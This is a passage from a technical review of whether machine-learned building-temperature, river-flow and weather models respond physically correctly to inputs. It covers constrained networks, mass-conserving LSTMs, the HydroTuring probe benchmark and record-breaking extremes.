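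Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ + a·Pₖ − b·(Tₖ − Oₖ) − c·(Tₖ − Nₖ)

Here O is the outdoor temperature and N is the temperature of the adjoining living room. The constant a converts power into a rise in temperature, while b and c determine how quickly heat passes outdoors and into the living room. For cooling, a separate positive constant d replaces a. Training adjusts these constants together with the neural network's weights.

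Adding the two parts gives

Tₖ₊₁ = (1 − b − c)·Tₖ + f(Dₖ, xₖ) + a·Pₖ + b·Oₖ + c·Nₖ

One extra unit of power raises the next temperature by a. At each later step, the room keeps a fraction 1 − b − c of this extra warmth and loses the rest. After i steps, the remaining effect is

a·(1 − b − c)ⁱ⁻¹

This is positive at every step if a > 0 and 1 − b − c > 0. Similarly, b > 0 ensures that warmer weather warms the room, and c > 0 ensures that a warmer living room does too. If b and c added up to 1.2, any extra warmth in the room would be multiplied by −0.2 at each step, so a burst of heating would leave the room colder two steps later than it would have been without the heating.

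Di Natale and colleagues set the initial value of a so that full power warms the room by 1 °C in two hours, or about 0.125 °C per step. They set b and c so that each cools the room by 1.5 °C in six hours when the air on the other side of the wall is 25 °C colder, which makes each about 0.0025 per step. With these values, the room keeps 99.5% of any extra warmth from one step to the next. A quarter-hour at full power makes it 0.125 °C warmer at first, about 0.08 °C warmer after a day and 0.03 °C warmer after three days.

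The guarantee holds for any function f and any heating schedule, including schedules not in the records. It requires that the power, the outdoor temperature and the room's total temperature not be inputs to f. If f received the room's total temperature, the extra warmth from the heating would also change f's output at the next step, and a badly fitted f could cancel or reverse the heating's effect.

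The first version did not force the constants a, b, c and d to stay positive during training. Di Natale and colleagues found that they stayed positive anyway, and a user can verify the guarantee by checking the four values in the trained model. A later version multiplies each starting value by an exponential, which is always positive, so the constants cannot change sign.

### Accuracy against a simple physical model

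Di Natale and colleagues compared the constrained network that had the lowest validation loss with a resistance-capacitance model. This simple physical model treats walls as resistances to heat flow and the room as a store of heat. The table gives the average absolute error over almost 2,000 forecasts.

| Time ahead | Physical model (°C) | Constrained network (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.19 | 0.31 |
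| 6 hours | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 12 hours | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 24 hours | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 48 hours | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| 72 hours | 1.48 | 0.88 |

After three days, the network's error was about 40% lower. Its error was higher in the first hour because, before each forecast, it predicts the previous three hours, so it can start the forecast at a slightly wrong temperature.

The comparison favors the network in some ways. The network was trained to minimize its error over the whole three days, whereas the physical model was fitted one step at a time, so its small errors could build up. Di Natale and colleagues also chose the network by its performance on the same validation data, and they acknowledge that a better physical model might exist. New forecasts began every hour and often overlapped, so they provide much less independent evidence than 2,000 separate three-day periods would.

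### What a correct sign does not settle

Fixing the sign of the response leaves its size open, as with gain constraints in process control. In the Dübendorf model, the size of the heating effect comes largely from the starting values. Expressed as the warming from four hours at full power, a moved only from 2 to 2.01 °C during training. The constants barely changed in four of the six trained networks and changed by at most 10–15% in the other two, which were also the least accurate.

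Di Natale and colleagues suggest estimating the starting values from past records, for example by timing how long the room takes to warm by 1 °C at full power. But the heating runs at full power mostly in cold weather, when the room is also losing heat. If the room took two hours to warm by 1 °C while it was 25 °C colder outside, then by the rule for b it lost 0.5 °C in that time, so the heating must have supplied enough warmth for 1.5 °C. A starting value of 1 °C would be a third too low. A controller that relied on it would supply 50% too much heat, even though the value had the correct sign.

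The free part can also learn some of the heating's effect. Suppose the heating comes on at six every January morning and warms the room by 1 °C by eight. Because the free part receives the month and the time of day, it can learn to add some of this rise from these inputs alone. If someone turns the heating off one morning, the model will still predict some of the usual warming. A response test cannot reveal the error, because the free part is identical in both runs and cancels when the modeller subtracts one from the other. The error would show only in a comparison with temperatures measured on a morning with the heating off. Di Natale and colleagues had no measured temperatures for the schedules they invented, so their paired runs confirm the sign of the response but not its size.

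The power input was an estimate. The apartment has one heat meter for five rooms, and Di Natale and colleagues divided its reading among the rooms according to how long each valve was open and the design flow of each room's pipes. If the meter reads 3 kW and the bedroom accounts for two of six units of design flow, its estimated power is 1 kW. If the bedroom's real flow is only 1.5 units and the other rooms still receive four, it actually gets about 0.8 kW. An error like this changes the size of the estimated effect per kilowatt but not its sign.

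The guarantee also doesn't cover sunlight, which enters only the free part of the model, so the model could still predict that more sun cools the room. Di Natale and colleagues consider this acceptable for choosing a heating schedule, because the sun's contribution is the same under every schedule. But such an error would matter to an architect using the model to choose window blinds.

### Networks that almost ignore the heating

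Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) found a less obvious failure in a follow-up on both bedrooms and the living room, *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*. They took a heating schedule recorded in one bedroom in March 2021, made a cooling schedule of the same size, and turned off the power in the other rooms. The LSTM's forecasts under heating, cooling and no power were almost the same, and in places the small differences between them had the wrong sign.

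The LSTM was still fairly accurate on the records, with an average error over three days of 1.27 °C, compared with 1.17 to 1.25 °C for three versions of the constrained network. Di Natale and colleagues suspect that the LSTM had learned how the room behaves under its usual controller. Windows cover the whole east side of the apartment, so the weather has a strong effect, and every controller used during the three years had kept the rooms in a comfortable range. A model could therefore predict the temperature from the weather, as long as the heating responded as usual.

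Penalizing wrong signs did not solve the problem. Di Natale and colleagues trained another network with an extra, heavily weighted loss term that grew with every negative derivative. The network's derivatives moved closer to zero, but the proportion of negative ones did not change. Shrinking a wrong response reduces the penalty, as does correcting it, and in this case training shrank the responses without correcting their signs. The average error was 1.37 °C, slightly higher than without the penalty.

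Models without neural networks had similar problems. One linear model, which predicted each temperature from earlier temperatures and the current inputs, had a negative heating coefficient for the living room. A simple physical model with positive constants responded in the right direction, but only weakly. Adding a neural network to correct this model's errors made the response stronger, but the combined model often predicted higher temperatures with cooling than with heating. When Di Natale and colleagues removed the power and the temperatures from the network's inputs, the combined model was guaranteed to respond in the right direction, and its average error fell from 1.79 to 1.50 °C.

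### How often unconstrained models fail

In the follow-up study, Di Natale and colleagues calculated more than two million derivatives for most of their networks. Negative values appeared only in the ordinary LSTM and the network with the penalty. The researchers published the distribution of the values but not the percentage that were negative, so the study shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

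Researchers have since used constrained networks in other buildings. The review *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation* (2025) lists uses in a tropical office and in radiant ceiling systems. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025) tested an LSTM and several networks with more structure on a student office in Syracuse, New York. They trained each type 30 times on records of 7 to 300 days and ran each model with heating or cooling set to −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 kW. Their measure, the temperature response violation, adds up the degrees by which the predicted temperature moves the wrong way.

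Networks that used only non-negative weights between the heating input and the temperature had no violations. The LSTM's violations grew as the training record became longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more varied weather made it harder for the LSTM to isolate the effect of the heating. The LSTM may instead have learned the controller's usual pattern of heating more thoroughly from a longer record. The students also moved out in April 2024, so the longest records may have mixed data from an occupied office and an empty one.

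In Syracuse, the LSTM was generally more accurate than the structured networks, but in Dübendorf the constrained networks had the lower average validation error, so a constraint's effect on accuracy can differ between buildings.

The closest thing to a failure rate comes from a simulated building. In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, neural networks that compare different points in a sequence, on a year of data. They then set the building to a range of indoor temperatures and heating levels and checked whether each model correctly predicted a rise or fall in temperature over the next 15 minutes.

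| Training data | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| One building under an ordinary controller | 76% |
| The same building with heating ramped up and down | 96% |
| Several buildings under ordinary controllers | 54% |

The ramps provided excitation, and the improvement from 76% to 96% came without any constraint on the network's structure. The model trained on several buildings did little better than random guessing would if rises and falls were equally common. Its training data did not include the test building, so its low score cannot be attributed to poor excitation alone.

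These percentages do not measure whether a model got the sign of the heating effect right. A warm room cools when the heating is off, and a model that always predicted a return to the usual 22 °C would get that case right without using the heating input. Koch and colleagues noticed that models trained without excitation often drifted back towards familiar temperatures, so the 76% may overstate how well that model had learned the effect of heating. The test also covered only one time step on one winter night, although Koch and colleagues report similar patterns at other times and call for broader tests.

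### When an unconstrained model is good enough

Some unconstrained models do learn the right response. Jiang and colleagues show two LSTMs with no violations and argue that a purely data-driven model that passes the test is ready to be used for control. They add that passing depended on a lucky set of trained parameters. During training, the LSTM's prediction error levelled off, but its violations kept fluctuating, so stopping a little earlier or later could change the result.

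Their test is also easier to pass than the derivative condition. A model that ignored the heating would have no violations, because its predicted temperature would never move the wrong way in response. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure checks the direction of the response but not its size, and that one of their LSTMs behaved unrealistically despite having no violations. They suggest measuring how the real room responds to several levels of heating, which would also check the size.

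Researchers have also tested unconstrained models in heating controllers. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (Raisch, Germann and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Stoffel and colleagues in a simulated office. Compared with a rule-based controller, a controller with an unconstrained neural network saved 8.4% of the energy, one with a detailed physical model saved 7.4%, and one with a simple physical model fitted to data saved 7.2%. In a later trial in a real building, Stoffel and colleagues found that a neural network predicted best, but an unconstrained linear model, refitted daily, gave the best control.

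These results show that some unconstrained models can be useful for control, but not that such a model will work when trained on ordinary records from another building. Raisch and colleagues note that unconstrained models typically need large records with plenty of excitation, which is often impractical in occupied buildings because it makes people uncomfortable and uses extra energy.

Raisch and colleagues' own method uses a neural network to estimate the resistances and capacitances of a simple physical model, which then makes the forecast. As long as these values are positive, heating warms the modelled room. In eight simulated buildings, a version pretrained on other buildings had the lowest and most consistent control costs of the methods compared, including an unconstrained network. They also tested its forecasts in three real buildings but did not let it control the heating there.

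## River models that produce floods without rain

In the Dübendorf apartment, the weather predicted the room temperature so well that an LSTM could almost ignore the heating. A similar shortcut exists for rivers in snowy regions, where air temperature alone predicts much of the flow because snow builds up every winter and melts every spring. In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM on records from the Ishikari River in Hokkaido, northern Japan. When they ran it with no precipitation, it still produced a spring flood.

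### The score on real years

For each day, the network received a year of daily precipitation and air temperature, averaged over the basin, and predicted the flow at a gauge about 27 km from the sea. A full year of input should in principle let a network add up the winter's snowfall before the melt begins. Yokoo and colleagues trained it on data from 1998–2009, checked for overfitting on 2010–2012 and tested it on 2013–2015. They repeated the training 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the most accurate network.

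Hydrologists usually score such a model by its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(Qₜ − Q̂ₜ)² / Σ(Qₜ − Q̄)²

Here Qₜ is the observed flow on day t, Q̂ₜ is the predicted flow and Q̄ is the average observed flow. A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the average every day scores 0, and there is no lower limit. The Ishikari network scored 0.80 on the test years, so its squared errors totaled 20% of those from always predicting the average. Li and colleagues cite a guideline under which any score above 0.75 counts as very good.

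But the average flow is an easy baseline to beat on a river with a strong yearly cycle. If that cycle accounted for 60% of the variance in flow, predicting the average flow for each calendar date would score about 0.60 without any weather data.

### A spring flood from temperature alone

In their first experiment, Yokoo and colleagues set precipitation to zero and gave the network the average temperature for each day of the year. The predicted flow stayed low in winter, rose quickly as the air warmed, peaked at 558 m³/s and then fell abruptly. The peak was about half of what they give as the usual flow during the melt, 1,100 m³/s, which excludes the highest floods.

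Groundwater can keep a real river flowing for months without rain, but that supply shrinks. The network's output depends only on the last 365 days of input, so once those days contain no precipitation, the same yearly temperatures produce the same predicted flood every year, however long the drought lasts.

Yokoo and colleagues also made the whole year about 2 °C warmer or colder. In the warmer year, the network predicted more flow in winter and less during the melt, and in the colder year it predicted the reverse. A real snowy basin responds the same way, because in a warmer winter more of the precipitation runs off as rain and less remains as snow. Testing only the response to temperature would therefore have revealed no problem, even though the simulated basin contained no snow to melt.

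The training records explain much of this behavior. They covered 12 years in which average snow-season precipitation ranged only from about 2.4 to 4.3 mm per day. Every spring had both warm air and meltwater, so the network could fit most of the flood from temperature and use snowfall only to adjust the result. The network's structure also did not force it to predict zero flow when there was no water.

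### More snow and a smaller flood

In the second experiment, Yokoo and colleagues added the same amount of precipitation each day of the 160-day snow season and none during the rest of the year. They compared the resulting yearly flow with the flow in the run without precipitation. The last column of the table, calculated from their volumes, gives the share of each additional 2.08 km³ of water that reached the river.

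| Winter precipitation (mm/day) | Total water added (km³) | Extra flow (km³) | Share of total | Spring peak (m³/s) | Share of the latest addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.35 | 17% | 663 | 17% |
| 2 | 4.16 | 1.12 | 27% | 881 | 37% |
| 3 | 6.24 | 2.43 | 39% | 1,185 | 63% |
| 4 | 8.32 | 2.67 | 32% | 1,129 | 12% |
| 5 | 10.40 | 2.83 | 27% | slightly lower | 8% |

In the training records, the river carried about 87% of the basin's precipitation. In the network's predictions, only 17–39% of the added water reached the river, and the rest disappeared. The two figures are not quite comparable, because 87% is the total flow divided by the total precipitation over all seasons. But little water evaporates in a Hokkaido winter, so a real river would probably carry at least as large a share of the snow as of the summer rain.

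The network came closest to a realistic response between 2 and 3 mm per day, just below the winter average of 3.3 mm. Above 3 mm, more snow produced a lower spring peak. Extreme inputs do not fully explain this reversal, because some winters in the training records averaged more than 4 mm per day. But the inputs also had identical precipitation on 160 days in a row, unlike any real winter, and this may have contributed to the error.

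The experiment covers one river and one network with two weather inputs. Yokoo and colleagues acknowledge that the river, the inputs or the network's settings may have affected the result. They also did not report how the other 99 networks responded. Networks with similar accuracy can behave very differently outside the conditions they were trained on, as in D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic simulations. The result shows that a network with an NSE of 0.80 can create and lose large amounts of water, but not how often this happens.

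### A memory that resembles snow

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic about what these networks learn. In *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods*, they pointed to earlier work in which values in an LSTM's internal memory tracked the amount of snow in a basin, although the network had received no snow measurements. They took this as some evidence that the network had learned the physical process rather than spurious correlations.

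The evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a memory value that rises through each winter and falls each spring will correlate with the snowpack whether it reflects accumulated snowfall or the number of cold days. Yokoo and colleagues' first experiment separates the two explanations by removing the snow while keeping the cold.

Kratzert and colleagues had a better reason for optimism because their training data came from 531 basins across the United States. Cold winters and deep snow almost always come together in a single basin, but across many basins some cold winters are dry and others snowy, so a network that relies on temperature alone makes larger errors. The differences between basins partly supply the independent variation in temperature and snow that a single river cannot provide, although they may also reflect differences in soil, vegetation and terrain.

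### Physics probes on generated weather

Li and colleagues' benchmark, HydroTuring, standardizes experiments like those on the Ishikari into tests that anyone can run on any river model. Their November 2026 preprint describes 37 tests, called probes, of which 24 concern water, seven energy and six momentum. Eighteen of the probes compare two or more runs of the same case, much as Di Natale and colleagues compared heating schedules.

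A probe generates its own weather from a random seed, so that weather cannot have been in a model's training data. The model runs in a sealed software container, where it receives the weather and a description of the basin but not the limits it must meet. Each probe uses three to 12 seeds, and the model must pass on all of them. Most probes use the same invented basin, which covers 250 km² and has soil that can hold 320 mm of water.

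Paired runs detect models that ignore an input. One of Li and colleagues' test models calculates river flow without using temperature. More water should evaporate when the air is 3 °C warmer, but the model's flow stays the same, so it fails the test.

Li and colleagues also tested the probes. They built or adopted 18 models that obey the relevant physical law exactly and 59 with a deliberate defect. A probe enters the benchmark only if its exact models pass and its defective ones fail for the intended reason. One defective model outputs the average runoff for the time of year regardless of the weather, which is an extreme form of the Ishikari network's fault. This model must fail a probe with two years of drought for that probe to be included.

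Another model loses 15% of its incoming water but still has an NSE of 0.93. Flow records don't show how much water evaporates, so the fitting procedure can probably compensate for the leak by reducing the model's evaporation. The water-balance probe requires the model to output its evaporation and storage as well as its runoff. Li and colleagues ran the probe with 20 random weather series, and the leaky model failed on all of them.

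Testing on one weather series can miss a faulty model. A model that caps runoff at 25 mm a day behaves correctly in ordinary storms, and it passed the extreme-rain probe on four of ten seeds. If the probe used three of those ten seeds, it would detect the fault in 116 of the 120 possible combinations.

The pass limits are partly a matter of convention. For the water balance, Li and colleagues allow an error of 5% of precipitation. The models they evaluated had errors of at most 2.5%, while the leaky model had an error of 15%, so any limit between those values would pass and fail the same models. The gap between passing and failing models is smaller on other probes.

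### A flood-forecasting network under test

Li and colleagues ran the publicly released weights of an LSTM from the model family behind Google's global flood forecasts. It reports only runoff and river discharge, so they could score it on just 11 probes. It passed five and failed six:

| Change to the input | Requirement | Result for the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm made up to 10 times bigger | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% runs off |
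| Two years without rain | Runoff declines | Runoff stays near 0.3 mm/day |
| 120 mm storm added | No later day has less runoff | Runoff is 0.18 mm/day lower |
| Air 3 °C warmer | Runoff falls by at least 0.10 mm per mm of added evaporative demand | It falls by 0.088 mm |
| Snow falls as rain | Total runoff changes by at most 5% of that precipitation | It falls by 8.4% |
| Hourly instead of daily data | Volumes differ by at most 10% of precipitation | They differ by 73.8% |

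The LSTM failed most clearly in the extreme storms, where it turned only 35 mm (7%) of the 526 mm of added rain into runoff, although the soil could hold no more than 320 mm even if it started completely dry. A simple model that conserves water exactly turned between 56% and 100% of the added rain into runoff. In another test, the LSTM turned 32% of a smaller storm's added rain into runoff, so its response seems to flatten when the rain becomes extreme.

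The drought result resembles the Ishikari experiment. A flow of 0.3 mm per day from this basin is about 0.9 m³/s, and over two years it totals roughly 220 mm. Soil that started full of water could supply that much if nothing evaporated, but the flow would shrink as the soil dried. The LSTM's flow stayed almost constant, which Li and colleagues attribute to a minimum flow learned from the training basins.

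The other failures deserve less weight. Under warming, the LSTM's runoff changed in the right direction on all five seeds but by too little on three, and the result in the table narrowly missed a limit that Li and colleagues chose. The hourly probe mostly shows what happens when a daily model receives the wrong kind of data. The network has no input for time-step length, so it treats each hourly rainfall rate as a full day's rain. Operators need to know this, but it reveals little about what the network learned from its records.

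The network passed some of the tests by design, such as not responding to a storm before it arrives, but passing others depended on what it learned. After wet weather, it predicted 16.4 mm more runoff from a 60 mm storm than after dry weather, which is the right direction and a plausible amount. It also settled to a constant flow under constant weather and kept its total runoff within the limits set by rain and evaporation.

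Li and colleagues conclude that the LSTM failed every probe that took the input outside its training regime. That explanation fits the tenfold storm and the two-year drought better than the 3 °C of warming, since training on many basins probably covered a wide range of temperatures. The test setup also matters, because the LSTM normally uses more weather variables and basin attributes than the probes provide. Li and colleagues derived the missing weather variables from the available ones and set some basin attributes to their averages in the training data. Soil properties are probably among those attributes, in which case the network's inputs did not reflect how little water this soil could hold.

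### Large floods in real records

The failure on extreme rain does not necessarily make LSTMs a poor choice for forecasting large floods. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) reject the idea that data-driven models are likely to become unreliable in extreme events. Process-based models calculate flow from equations for processes such as snowmelt and drainage. Li and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that deep networks get worse more quickly than well-calibrated process-based models on events beyond their training records, but Frame and colleagues found the opposite.

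Frame and colleagues used records from 498 basins in the United States. They sorted the years in each basin by the return period of the year's largest flow. A flow with a five-year return period has a 20% chance of being exceeded in any one year. They trained the networks only on years whose largest flow had a return period of five years or less, and all the test years had larger floods. The table gives the median results across the basins, and its last column shows how far each model underestimated the highest 2% of flows.

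| Model | NSE | Underestimate of high flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | 17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | 24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | 31% |
| US National Water Model | 0.67 | 20% |

Frame and colleagues recalibrated the Sacramento model, a simple process-based model, on the same years used to train the networks. They could not recalibrate the National Water Model, which had an advantage because its developers had calibrated it on 2009–2013, years within the test period. Even so, the LSTM had the smallest average error in peak flow for most sizes of flood. The National Water Model did slightly better for floods with return periods between 25 and 100 years.

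A year with a large flood can have a higher NSE even when the errors grow, because flow varies more in that year and this increases the denominator in the formula. The high NSE values therefore do not mean that extreme years were easier to predict. All four models had larger average errors in peak flow as the floods became rarer, and all underestimated the highest flows.

These results are compatible with the LSTM's failure on HydroTuring. The LSTM trained on all 498 basins at once, and a storm that is extreme for one basin may be ordinary for another. It could have learned about heavy rain from wetter basins even though Frame and colleagues had removed the large floods of the basin in question. But no basin gave it an example of a storm ten times larger than the largest in its record. The Ishikari network had no other basins to learn from. Data-driven weather models face a related problem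 when they forecast record-breaking heat or wind.

Frame and colleagues compared predictions with actual floods, while Li and colleagues changed one input and checked the model's response. A water manager who wants tomorrow's flow from a measured storm has good reason to prefer the LSTM. Someone designing a dam for a storm larger than any on record also needs the model's response to be right, and the NSE on past floods is weak evidence of that.

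### Networks that cannot create water

The mass-conserving LSTM in Frame and colleagues' comparison addresses the Ishikari network's most obvious fault. It follows the design in *MC-LSTM* (2021) and treats each memory cell as a store of water measured in millimetres. Precipitation is the only input that adds water, while temperature and the others control only where the water goes.

On each day, the network divides the precipitation x among its cells according to a set of fractions i that add up to 1. It also moves water between cells with a matrix R, whose columns each add up to 1. If c is the water left from the previous day, the cells now contain

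m = R·c + i·x

A gate o, with a value between 0 and 1 for each cell, then releases part of the water and leaves the rest for the next day:

outflow = o·m

new store = (1 − o)·m

For any trained weights, the outflow plus the new store equals the old store plus the day's precipitation. If precipitation stops, the network can release only what its cells already contain, so it cannot produce a flood every spring during a permanent drought.

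A basin also loses water to evaporation and to deep groundwater, so Frame and colleagues reserved one cell for these losses and excluded its outflow from the predicted river flow. This keeps the total balance exact, but it lets the network send too much water to that cell. A network of this kind could lose the equivalent of the leaky model's 15% and record it as evaporation, because conservation alone does not constrain the loss by the energy available for evaporating water.

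The constraint also does not guarantee that more rain produces more flow, because the gates depend on the inputs and on how the water is distributed among the cells. Suppose a basin stores 100 mm and the gate releases 5% of it, or 5 mm. If 20 mm of added rain raises the store to 120 mm but also reduces the gate to 4%, the network releases only 4.8 mm, so it predicts less flow after more rain even though it conserves water.

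Li and colleagues found failures like this in a related design, the mass-conserving perceptron. At each of the five stages of training they tested, its error over the whole water balance was below 0.001% of precipitation, but it failed two to six other tests. At one late stage, doubling a storm produced 1.17 mm of extra runoff for each extra millimetre of rain, with the surplus coming from the network's stores. A wetter basin also released 2.3 mm less runoff from a 60 mm storm than a drier one, and rain on one day reduced the flow on a later day.

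More training did not steadily reduce the number of probes the network failed. It failed five after three passes through the training data, two after 27, four after 619, and six after both 2,707 and 2,999. Similarly, the prediction error of the heating models in Syracuse levelled off while their violations kept fluctuating. Li and colleagues suggest running the probes on saved versions of a network and choosing among them based on both the results and accuracy.

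Forcing a model to conserve water can also reduce its accuracy. The network in *MC-LSTM* predicted river flow better than the other mass-conserving models but slightly worse than an ordinary LSTM. Frame and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy in years with extreme floods, although they had expected the constraint to help when rainfall exceeded anything in training. They argue that a constraint only narrows the set of functions a network can represent, so it improves predictions only if it helps training find a better function.

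Errors in the rainfall data may be another reason. If gauges record 80 mm when 100 mm has fallen, and 90 mm reaches the river, a model that conserves mass has to take at least 10 mm from its stores to match the flood. An ordinary LSTM can learn that the gauges in such basins usually read low. Correcting for this improves the forecast, but it also lets the network produce water that no gauge recorded.

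### What the pass rates compare

Models built from physical equations failed HydroTuring's probes about as often as learned ones. The 22 process-based models passed 76% of the probes Li and colleagues could score them on, and the seven learned or hybrid models passed 74%. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's class does not predict its physical consistency.

The 74% pass rate is weak evidence about purely data-driven models, because the flood-forecasting LSTM is the only one of the seven models in that group that is purely data-driven. Five of the others are training stages of the mass-conserving perceptron, which passed 78 of its 101 scored probes. The sixth is a hybrid that contains an explicit water model, and it passed 15 of 21. The LSTM passed five of 11, or 45%, but it faced a different set of probes from most process-based models, so even its pass rate cannot be compared directly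 with theirs.

The process-based models still had faults. One held 20.3 mm of water on leaves with a capacity of 2 mm. Another evaporated 27% more water than the atmosphere could take up. A third closed its water balance to within 2.5% over the whole record but gained or lost too much water in 133 of 1,316 storms. When a test withdrew 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, 20 of the 27 scored models showed no change in any part of their water balance.

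Models other than the LSTM also responded incorrectly to an added storm. Eight of the 28 models scored on this test, including the hybrid, predicted less runoff on some later day. In one run, the hybrid also produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain. Building physical equations into a model therefore does not guarantee that its predictions will satisfy them once its parameters have been fitted and it has been connected to new inputs.

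Of the 1,184 planned pairings of a model with a probe, 49% could not be scored, usually because the model did not output a quantity that the probe needed. This favors models with few outputs, such as the LSTM, which was not scored on any test of its water balance.

When a model fails a probe, the cause is also not always clear, because the invented basin may be unlike those in its training data. Li and colleagues found that two of the verdicts on the hybrid changed with the value chosen for climate seasonality, a basin attribute that the probe does not supply. They plan a version with real basins and generated weather, which would remove part of this uncertainty.

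### Streamflow in a warmer climate

Warming is a practical test of the same problem, because planners want to predict a river's flow at temperatures outside its records. If precipitation stays the same and the air warms, more water should evaporate and less should reach the river over the year, except in basins with glaciers, where melting ice can temporarily increase the flow.

In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) examined how three deep-learning models and three process-based models respond to higher temperatures and to changes in potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate and pass through plants if the supply never ran short. Potential evapotranspiration usually rises with temperature in the records, but it also depends on sunlight, humidity and wind. A network can therefore learn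 to use temperature as a proxy for it, and the proxy may fail when the climate changes.

The same two researchers had earlier trained an LSTM on 15 snow-fed watersheds that drain into California's Central Valley. It had an average NSE of 0.86 on the test years, compared with 0.79 for the best of three process-based models. They then raised the input temperatures by 1 to 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. The LSTM correctly moved runoff from summer to winter, but in six watersheds it also predicted that warming would increase total runoff. None of the process-based models predicted an increase in any watershed.

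In the Feather River basin, the process-based models predicted that each degree of warming would reduce yearly flow by 16 to 26 mm, while the LSTM predicted a slight increase. A likely reason is that warm days in the records often coincide with melting snow and high flow, whereas extra evaporation appears only as a small shortfall spread over many months. The LSTM can reduce its daily errors much more by learning the link between warmth and high flow than by learning the effect of evaporation.

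Testing the network on warmer years did little to reveal the problem. When the two researchers trained it on the 15 coldest years and tested it on the ten warmest, its average NSE was still 0.79. Historical warm and cold years differ by less than the projected warming, and NSE depends mostly on the daily rise and fall of the river, so a small error in the yearly total hardly affects it.

They also trained the network to predict both river flow and the evaporation calculated by a process-based model. It reproduced that evaporation almost perfectly, with an NSE of 0.98, but the number of watersheds with the wrong response to warming barely changed. When they added soil moisture as a third output, that number increased. Nothing required the predicted flow and evaporation to add up to the available water, so the network could predict more of both.

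Giving the network the evaporation calculated by a process-based model worked better, but only with one of the three models. The network's projections then depended on whether that model had calculated evaporation correctly. The simplest improvement was to train on more varied data. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States gave mostly realistic responses and predicted higher runoff mainly in glacial areas, where an increase may be correct.

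HydroTuring's warming probe suggests how such a network gets the direction right. The flood-forecasting LSTM responded more strongly to warming when Li and colleagues changed the basin's long-term climate attributes along with the daily temperatures. Part of its response therefore seems to come from differences between cold and warm basins, rather than from how any one river behaves in a warm year. This is useful if a warming basin comes to behave like one that is already warm. But its soils and forests may take decades or longer to change, and until then the network could predict the right direction but the wrong amount of water.

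## Weather models beyond the record they were trained on

A river model trained on hundreds of basins can learn about heavy rain from the wetter ones. Data-driven global weather models learn from every region of the Earth, and on ordinary days several of them forecast better than the best physics-based systems. Researchers disagree about how well they forecast weather outside the range of their training data.

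### Learning from a reconstruction of past weather

Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, two of the best-known neural networks for weather forecasting, were trained on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model, which fills gaps in the station, balloon and satellite data with values consistent with the laws of motion. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points about 28 km apart.

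If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, the network is a function F with

x(t + Δt) = F(x(t))

The time step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Training adjusts F until its output is, on average, as close as possible to the reanalysis at the later time. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the computer applies F 40 times in a row.

The network F contains no equation of motion or conservation law, so it has to learn any balance between wind and pressure from examples in the reanalysis. Nobody controls the atmosphere, so these records are free of the feedback that caused errors in the room models. Their main weakness is coverage. The 39 years from 1979 to 2017 contain about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals, and may not include a heatwave that occurs in a region once a century.

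### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI weather models on weather outside the local record. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same grid point and calendar month in 1979–2017. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so the number of separate events is much smaller.

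The study compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three networks predicted wind more accurately at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest at short ones. The same pattern appeared in 2018 and in versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for operational use.

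The networks' forecasts were too cool during record heat, too warm during record cold and too weak during record wind. When Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the networks "overestimate cold records", they mean that the predicted temperatures were too high.

The networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. If a hard cap held a forecast at an old record of 38 °C, the error would be 1 °C on a 39 °C day and 3 °C on a 41 °C day.

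The networks also predicted too few record-breaking events and tended to make errors on the same events as each other. This suggests a cause in the shared data or training method, as it does when copies of one network all fail in the same way.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding in *GraphCast* (2022) that the network identified unusually hot summer conditions better than HRES five and ten days ahead. That test used the hottest 2% of conditions for each place and time of year, and a 39-year record contains many examples of those.

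### Forecasting an average

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison with HRES is unfair. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C. When the record is 40 °C, that forecast is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it can predict 42 °C.

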